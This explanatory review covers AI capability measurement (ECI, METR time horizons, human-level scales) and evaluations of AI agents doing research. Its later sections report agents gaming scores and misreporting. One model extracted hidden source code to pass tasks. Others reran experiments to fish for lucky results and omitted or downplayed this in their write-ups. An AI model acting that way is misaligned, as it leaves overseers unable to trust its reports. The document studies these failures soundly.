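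The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, although some of the changes were tiny. Qwen3 improved at planning and got worse at using tools, while Gemma 3 did the reverse. Gemma 3 had gained little in mathematics, so it had less to transfer, but that doesn't explain why its planning got worse. If mathematics training had only raised a general ability, neither model should have got worse on so many tests.

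Cheng, Huang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that training changes which strategies a model prefers. They compared Qwen3's answers to 240 questions before and after training. Given the same number of attempts per question, it used an average of 3.24 different strategies before training and 2.66 after. On one programming problem, the model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts before training. After training only on mathematics, it used a faster search method in 11 of 16 attempts. A preferred strategy helps on a new task if it works there, and hurts if the model uses it instead of the one the task needs.

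Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares training on mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning, using a guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of the usual score. Mathematics training helped in every other domain and raised the minimum for general reasoning by 25.9 points. Training in the other domains didn't help with mathematics, and training on database queries lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4 points. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also reports uneven transfer. Gains were large on tasks similar to the training data but inconsistent elsewhere, and could disappear on tasks that needed a different pattern of reasoning.

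These experiments rule out the simplest version of both views, at least for the models tested. Training on one subject often improves others, so the abilities aren't fully separate, but the gains vary widely and a few subjects get worse. The models are much smaller than the leading ones, and a larger model might transfer more. The experiments also show that a general factor could easily arise without much transfer. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on all six domains together, it did about as well in each as a version trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better, so a developer can raise every score at once by training on every domain.

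For research, the most relevant transfer is from tasks with checkable answers to tasks that need judgement. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that this transfer is weaker than the reverse. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers for quality, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But training with an automatic check of the answer soon stopped improving open-ended responses, whichever prompts were used. The models were small, and answering chat requests is very different from choosing a research question. Still, if the same holds for the leading models, developers can't count on more mathematics and programming practice to produce good research judgement, and will need a way to reward that judgement directly.

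## Whether a capability trend can be extended to human level

The two best-known charts of AI progress look very different. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, while METR's time horizons double every few months, so their curve steepens. In an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that the charts show the same progress on differently stretched axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself. This challenges forecasts that extend such a line to human level. Even if the units are sound, a forecaster still has to work out where humans fall on the scale.

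### Where the index gets its units

The ECI's units come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to turn benchmark scores into capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, moving from 50% to 88% counts as two units of progress, and moving from 88% to 98% counts as nearly two more. With a straight line instead of an S-curve, the second move would count about a quarter as much as the first.

The benchmark results barely help to choose between an S-curve and a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. Lewis points to a comparison that Ho and colleagues made while developing the method behind the index, in which the S-curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%.

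Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because most reasonable curves give the chart a similar overall shape. A model's ECI score also correlates at about 0.97 with its rank among the other models. But ranks can put models in the right order and still mislead about how fast they are improving. If a company has a far better model than anyone else's, releasing it in one step raises the top rank by one, while reaching the same model through a hundred small releases raises it by a hundred.

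He worries more that people design new benchmarks to suit the current models, because they want tests that separate those models. The ECI allows benchmarks to differ in difficulty and slope, but only by assuming that one S-curve, shifted and stretched, fits them all. Without that assumption, Lewis says, the scores determine only which model is ahead.

This could explain part of the acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived along with many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. If most new tests involve reasoning, the index increasingly measures reasoning, and reasoning models' scores on it rise faster than their other abilities would justify. METR's tasks could have a similar effect. They combine a set of very short software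 actions with a set of longer jobs, and progress speeds up at about the point where models move from the first set to the second.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if progress really had sped up and the index had correctly accounted for the steeper tests. Progress at OpenAI and Anthropic also sped up at different times. New benchmarks should have affected both companies at about the same time, so this difference counts against the acceleration being purely artificial.

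Epoch AI maintains that the ECI scale is linear in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It accepts that other things people care about need not rise in step with the ECI, but says that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. Lewis replies that nobody can check whether two rises are equally impressive, and that the scale did poorly on the one informal check available. By Ho and colleagues' method, GPT-5 may have gained twice as much over GPT-4 as GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3, but the earlier jump had impressed many people more. Ho and colleagues suggested that the data on early models were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump less noticeable. Lewis thinks the units simply reflect the method.

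He allows that people can know more than the order. Most would agree, for example, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland, even though democracy has no unit. People can also tell that some gaps between AI models are larger than others, but these rough comparisons are not precise enough to determine a trend's slope. One commenter on the essay wrote that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis.

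### Minutes and doublings

METR's time horizon seems to avoid the problem, because a minute is a real unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as a more intuitive way to compare models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits this equation to the results:

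p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, and h is the model's time horizon. If t equals h, the chance is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1 and a horizon of four hours, a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour task. The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR gets the difficulty by timing people or estimating how long they would take, instead of inferring it from the models' scores.

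Lewis's best example compares two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which has one of 719. The upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people would call it a bigger advance than the whole earlier history of AI. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade was 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from one minute to 293. Any quantity that keeps doubling gives the same odd result on a linear scale.

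So a minute is a poor unit of AI capability. Lewis suggests that this is due more to people than to AI. When a task gets a little harder for someone, the time it takes is multiplied rather than extended by a few minutes. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers at jobs that came from maintaining METR's code, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, models that improve at a steady rate should have a horizon that doubles steadily. The share of METR's tasks that models complete fits this, rising by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon.

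The two charts also agree fairly well in comparable units. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that a five-point rise corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before the latest update.

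Even doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a series of models improved at a constant rate, its horizon would grow quickly through the easier range and then seem to slow down.

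METR had already made fairly modest claims for its numbers. In January, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR saw little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It does defend the rate of doubling over several years. If every person METR tested had taken twice as long, every model's horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same.

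*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, supports METR on this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the times for tasks that people had failed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR tested were unusually fast or slow. A possible bias remains if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the doubling time as well.

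### Running out of tasks

The stable doubling time is evidence about the range that the tasks cover, and models keep reaching the end of that range. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. By March 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks, but none longer than 30 hours. That month, METR (2026) found that the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7 without the publicly available tasks. A handful of tasks accounted for most of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks.

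In the same analysis, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better. Removing the model's occasional failures at easy tasks made the fitted curve fall more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* since May 2026 that this suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cheating later made the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure too. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it discarded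 those attempts, it got 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. The exponential trend has therefore continued on tasks a computer can check, but Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks needing judgement.

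Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR reported in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work, partly because models saw the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, so a gap between two fields can persist while both improve.

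### What a forecast needs from its units

Some claims about AI progress require only a ranking, such as a forecast that next year's best model will beat this year's or a report that a model has outscored experts on a particular test. Saying that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale with equal intervals. Saying that AI is halfway to human level also requires an agreed starting point.

Predicting when AI will reach human level doesn't require units that match a true quantity of capability, as long as progress measured in those units keeps its pace. Astronomers can predict an eclipse without a theory of what time is, because the motions involved are regular. But several regular patterns fit the record of AI progress. Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well each predicted later results. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, did best on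 three of its four measures. Several curves that bend upwards also did well, and they would reach any distant target much sooner.

METR's January account includes the extreme case of an AI that could do everything people do. Such an AI would presumably have an infinite time horizon, so at some point the doublings should come faster and faster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built that idea into its model of AI progress. According to METR, changing how quickly the doublings speed up in the model could move the forecast for an automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there was little data to estimate that rate.

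The distance to the target matters too. Suppose the best model scored 100, 110 and 120 in three successive years. If human level is 130, the trend reaches it in one year. Squaring all the scores and extending the latest yearly gain changes that only slightly, to about 13 months. If human level is 200, the forecast is eight years on the original scale and about 11 on the squared one. Doubts about units are therefore a much stronger objection to a forecast for the 2030s than to one for next year.

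Even a trend measured in good units may not continue. Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure of AI progress, because a dollar has a meaning outside any benchmark. But a reader pointed out that Anthropic's revenue, on its current trend, would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years. The growth would stop before then for lack of customers. Extending a capability trend likewise requires some reason to think that whatever drives it will last as long as the forecast.

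### Where people go on the scale

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, but it doesn't define a human level of capability. Lewis cites about 1.5 hours as the 50% horizon of METR's own human testers. Leading models are far beyond that, yet nobody takes this to mean they are many times better engineers. METR says its testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Outside a test, people also spend years on a single project.

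Forecasters therefore choose a threshold, such as a month of work. METR originally expected AI to reach it in 2030. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a month's 167 working hours in about seven months. It is less clear what that would mean, because METR's earlier tasks were self-contained, while most month-long human jobs involve other people. METR says one can't even tell from those tasks whether an AI with a three-year horizon works alone for three years or needs a manager's feedback along the way. Research tasks are also hard to measure this way, because a task has a human duration only if the people who attempt it succeed. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915, but most would never have managed it.

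The most direct attempt to put people and models on one scale is General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which extends Ho and colleagues' method by treating groups of people as if they were models. The groups range from average humans through skilled generalists and domain experts to committees of experts. To fit people and models on one axis, the Lab had to leave out eight benchmarks on which they find different things hard. It warns that a model at the level of a domain expert matches experts only on the Lab's "specific, closed-ended" sets of tasks.

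People solve most of the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI, but skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA Diamond, a science test on which random guessing gets 25%. Many models do well on GPQA and badly on ARC-AGI. If capability were a single quantity, whoever had more of it should do better on every benchmark. A person who beats a model on ARC-AGI but loses to it on GPQA would then have to be both more and less capable than the model.

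In September 2026 the Lab published a version with four axes, which predicts each score like this:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities. The four a's are how much the benchmark depends on each ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. On an exam with four options per question, g is 25%. Someone whose weighted abilities equal the difficulty should score 62.5%, halfway between guessing and full marks. ARC-AGI depends mostly on one ability and GPQA on another, so a person can now score higher than a model on ARC-AGI but lower on GPQA.

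The equation adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. That assumption is questionable for research, where writing better code doesn't help someone who has chosen a pointless experiment. The Lab also tried an equation in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation didn't converge.

Missing data are the main weakness. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many different sets of axes fit so few scores equally well, so the Lab's repeated runs produced different axes. To narrow them down, the Lab assumed that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each release in a family of models is probably better than the one before, especially after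 a long gap. With these assumptions, every run produced the same four axes, which predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single axis did.

These assumptions are reasonable, but they build in part of what a forecaster would want to learn from the data. In the human scores that the Lab collected, experts had mostly taken the hard benchmarks, while other people had mostly taken the easy ones. The Lab's claim that experts are also better at abstract puzzles therefore rests partly on the assumed order. Expecting each model to beat its predecessor also makes finding an upward trend a little more likely, though the data can override that expectation.

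The table shows results from the six runs, out of ten, that agreed with one another, and the dates when the recent trend would reach further tiers.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in summer 2026 | Forecast crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average humans, near skilled generalists | Domain experts in spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
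| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology tests | Probably above every tier | None left |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | Reaching skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Unknown, since nobody has run these tests on them | None |

The other four runs explained the scores equally well but placed humans differently on two axes. On the agentic axis, they placed the human tiers low enough that the best models would soon pass all of them. On the fluid axis, they placed people higher, leaving the best models still below average humans. Even among the six runs that agreed, the 95% intervals for some crossing dates extend to around 2035. The present data are therefore not enough to tell whether AI has passed an average person at abstract puzzles, though four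 runs out of ten does not mean a 40% probability. The Lab says that better data on human scores would help most, especially on the agentic axis, where the tiers depend on a handful of measurements.

The science axis is the most instructive for research, and every model since 2023 has scored above all its human tiers. On one chemistry test, domain experts scored 43% and the best model 81%, but the Lab attributes such results more to breadth of recall than to the ability to do science. AI models have not been doing expert science since 2023, so crossing the human level on this axis is not enough. None of the four axes measures choosing a question, designing an experiment or deciding when to abandon an idea. The agentic axis comes closest, because its benchmarks involve long pieces of work, but someone else sets the assignment. So even if every date in the table proves right, we can't use it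 to predict when AI will be able to do research.

### How long AI takes to cross the human range

AI could take months or decades to get from the level of an average person to that of the best expert. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that this gap is tiny, because human brains differ far less from each other than from the brains of mice or chimpanzees. On his view, an AI that climbed slowly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee might pass an average person and Einstein almost at once.

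In games, AI has mostly taken decades to move through the range of human ability. The researcher Katja Grace found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved over decades, though their success against top players can look sudden. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old only with a large head start. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

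Grace uses harmful mutations to explain why human performance varies so widely even though human brains are similar. Each generation acquires new mutations, which make some people worse at a task, just as breaking random parts makes a machine worse. A wide gap between a good machine and a damaged one doesn't show how hard it was to build the good one, or how hard it would be to improve it. Practice widens the range further in a game like chess, where a complete beginner plays nearly as badly as anyone could.

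The choice of games may exaggerate how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability. People tend to compete with computers at tasks where both have a chance of winning, and a task is more likely to stay that way for years if the human range is wide. Nobody holds contests at compiling spreadsheets, for example, because computers would win easily. AI can also seem to stay at human level for a long time when it is far better than people at one part of a task and far worse at another.

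The dispute is again partly about units. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from chimpanzee to human is much larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract (5 against 2), but smaller if we divide (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5). How far Einstein was from an average person likewise depends on a scale that nobody has. Once someone has chosen which people mark the two ends, the number of years AI takes to get from one to the other does not depend on such a scale, but it does depend on how fast AI is improving at the time.

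AI is now improving much faster than chess programs did. The Lab forecasts that the best models will go from skilled generalists to committees of experts on the agentic axis in less than a year, and from average humans to top performers on the fluid axis in about two. These forecasts predate Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored above the ECI's trend, so models may reach these levels sooner. At that speed, using the best experts instead of average people as the standard would delay "human level" by only a year or two. That is less than the uncertainty about where people belong on these axes, since the ten runs differ even on whether AI has entered the human range at abstract puzzles.

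## How well AI carries out open-ended research

The benchmarks behind the capability scales rarely require a model to take a research project from a question to a finished answer, so several groups have given AI agents whole projects and judged the results. The best agents do well, and sometimes beat people, when the goal is to improve a numerical score and known methods can improve it. They have done much worse when they had to invent a new method, even with a score to improve. They have also failed when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

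### A race with a fixed score

In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set level of error in predicting new text, using as few training steps as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 attempts by AI agents. The company gave each agent eight high-end chips and several days, but no internet access.

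The agents began with a program that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600, though the contest had not yet formally accepted it. To claim a record, an agent had to run its program eight times from fixed random starting points and get an average error low enough that luck alone would produce it only about once in a thousand tries.

| Model | Steps needed after one day | Steps needed at the end | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
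|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Fable 5 removed 564 of the 690 steps between the starting program and the human record, but its run lasted 8.7 days, compared with 2.9 for Opus 5. After one day it led Opus 5 by only 35 steps, less than the typical gap of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one. The order of closely ranked models is therefore uncertain, but the gap of about 500 steps between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be chance.

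Almost all the models found the same useful ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly wrong estimate of how much results vary by chance, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the variation itself.

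These are signs of research judgement, which critics say that current training neglects. But the agents showed it on a task where each experiment quickly gave a numerical result. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes all resembled ones already in the literature. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or a consequence of the contest. It also cites a similar test by the AI company Intology, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. The high score may therefore not carry over even to other versions of the speedrun.

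### Agents and people on the same benchmarks

Anthropic has compared agents with human researchers on problems closer to its own work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score.

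The score combined three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scored zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on one test. The leading methods for all ten behaviours also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

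The small models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the headline result does not reflect this. Chen and colleagues checked for such side effects, but with so few test questions that they could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers. The agents overtook the best human idea in an average of 6.4 hours.

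This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them, while the agents learned from every result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for side effects. The researchers might have fixed some of the failed ideas with a second attempt.

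Chen and colleagues then gave the human ideas to new agents, which partly removes this unfairness. In 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea and could improve or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own starting point. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents don't seem to have been missing ideas that the people could supply on these problems. However, all the agents had read the same survey of published methods and relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach.

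A language model scored the human ideas as no more original than the agents' winning methods. For sycophancy, the agents' methods scored 39 and the human ideas 36, and for power seeking the scores were 42 and 41. These scores are weak evidence, but they suggest that experts given eight hours and a benchmark also rely on familiar methods.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people at another problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. These studies are good evidence that agents can search for solutions on a scale that people can't match, but they don't test whether agents can find the problem in the first place. People chose the ten behaviours and checked the benchmarks by hand. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has nothing to improve against if nobody has noticed a failure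 or built a test for it.

### Inventing a method

A harder kind of test still uses a score but requires a method that isn't in the literature available to the agent. Kirgis and colleagues list one such benchmark, ResearchGym, which covers five recent AI papers. The agent gets each paper's data, the earlier methods and the testing code, but not the new method. A program then scores the full project and 39 smaller tasks. Automatic scoring makes the test easy to repeat, but it can't give credit for a good idea that doesn't raise the score. Because the papers are public, the answers may also be in the training data of later models.

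Epoch AI tried to avoid that problem by using a recent paper that the models had not seen. In its test (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training, and it had to beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and no internet access. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the unseen paper's technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

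On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and left out improvements that came only from lucky reruns, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both write-ups suggested otherwise. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a better score, and their logs show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. Someone who delegates research to such an agent has to check all of the work, which uses up some of the time the agent saves.

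Fable 5 did best in the speedrun but made no progress on Epoch's test, although a computer could score both tasks. A small budget doesn't obviously explain the difference, since Fable 5's best speedrun used about 1,700 GPU-hours, though each experiment in Epoch's test probably used more compute. A more likely reason is that the speedrun rewarded many small improvements of kinds the models already knew, while Epoch's starting method was strong enough that the agents needed something new. If so, having a score to improve isn't enough for agents to do good research, even if it helps a lot.

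One invention is a very small sample. SDPO is also a published success, and most people who try to invent a training method don't produce anything comparable. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities on frontier AI research. That may have lowered its result in Epoch's test, although Fable 5 still came first in the speedrun.

Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their results are hard to interpret because both had training data recent enough to include the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra scored higher than any other model, using a method that partly reproduced SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Its score reflects memory and engineering at least as much as invention, so it can't show that newer models are better inventors.

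The newer models still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. The older Fable 5 didn't match the paper's result either, even when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Low scores on this test therefore come partly from trouble making a good idea work, not only from a lack of ideas. To test whether the next model can invent, Epoch will need another paper published after that model's training data ends.

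### Papers written by agents

Research without an agreed score needs people to judge it. Developers first submitted agents' papers to conferences without telling reviewers which ones the agents had written. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference.

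The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues add that the developers had submitted three papers, about two of which would have been accepted if all three had been average. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. That is a higher standard, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

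Blind review prevents reviewers from marking a paper down because an AI wrote it. Its main weakness as a test is that agents can produce papers so cheaply that a developer can submit dozens and announce only the one that succeeds. An acceptance therefore shows that a system can sometimes write a passable paper, but not how often. A reviewer with only a few hours may also miss that a result is wrong or merely repeats earlier work.

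### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues use what they call a shadow evaluation to scrutinise an agent's research more closely. The agent receives the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing for a conference. The agent can't have memorised the findings or look them up, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

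Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether a language model's "persona" can be divided into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data and can lose accuracy without warning when the data change. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when a change in the data was harmless, and that would work without access to the correct answers.

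Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for chips, and full web access. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. The limit was originally five days, but the team added a day after both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer considered too weak.

The engineering went better than expected. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the 11 coauthors who answered the question had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. But the agents' papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject").

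Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures, and the TabPFN run illustrates most of them. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, largely on the basis of artificial changes to its data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail. The agent had misjudged how much evidence a publishable claim needs. It also had more than 100 hours left but never went back to try a different approach.

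The agents also failed to respond creatively to criticism. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewer didn't recommend acceptance in any of 15 rounds. The agents mainly added caveats and narrowed their claims. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, noticed that each time the agent discarded a hypothesis, the next one was less interesting. A human researcher might have redesigned the experiment instead.

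The agents also used their resources badly and gradually stopped following instructions. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, once it had found a method that seemed to work. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The graders did find the agents' early ideas reasonable. The persona agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely, which Africa considered surprising. Kirgis and colleagues also found no serious attempt to cheat. The agents began with claims that would have been easy to promote and dropped them when the evidence went against them.

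That contrasts sharply with Epoch's test, and the choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The same model inflated its score in Epoch's test, possibly because lucky reruns could raise that score. Most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught in their own agents also involved raising a score through lucky reruns. An automatic score may therefore make agents more productive but their reports less trustworthy.

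### How much the rejections prove

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The 12 coauthors surveyed beforehand gave a median forecast of a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Even if that forecast were right and the two results were independent, both papers would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The reviews are better evidence than the number of failures, because the graders described basic errors of reasoning rather than papers that narrowly missed acceptance.

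The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote in a side note that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which suggests he had his own approach in mind. But the AI reviewers, which had no earlier work to defend, made many of the same criticisms, though one recommended accepting early drafts. Grading by a panel of experts who didn't know who had written each paper would be a stronger test.

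A bigger limitation is that no person attempted the same task in the same time. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing power. The experiment therefore shows that the agents' work fell short of good conference papers, but not that a skilled researcher would have done better in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use all the resources they had, and that the graders objected to the choice of data and the reasoning, not the number of experiments. This is a good reason to doubt that more time would have helped the agents, but it doesn't show how a person would have done.

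The results also depend on the software around the model. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, objects that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring look like properties of the whole system, not of the model alone. In advance, 11 of the 12 coauthors said that better software would or might fix a failure.

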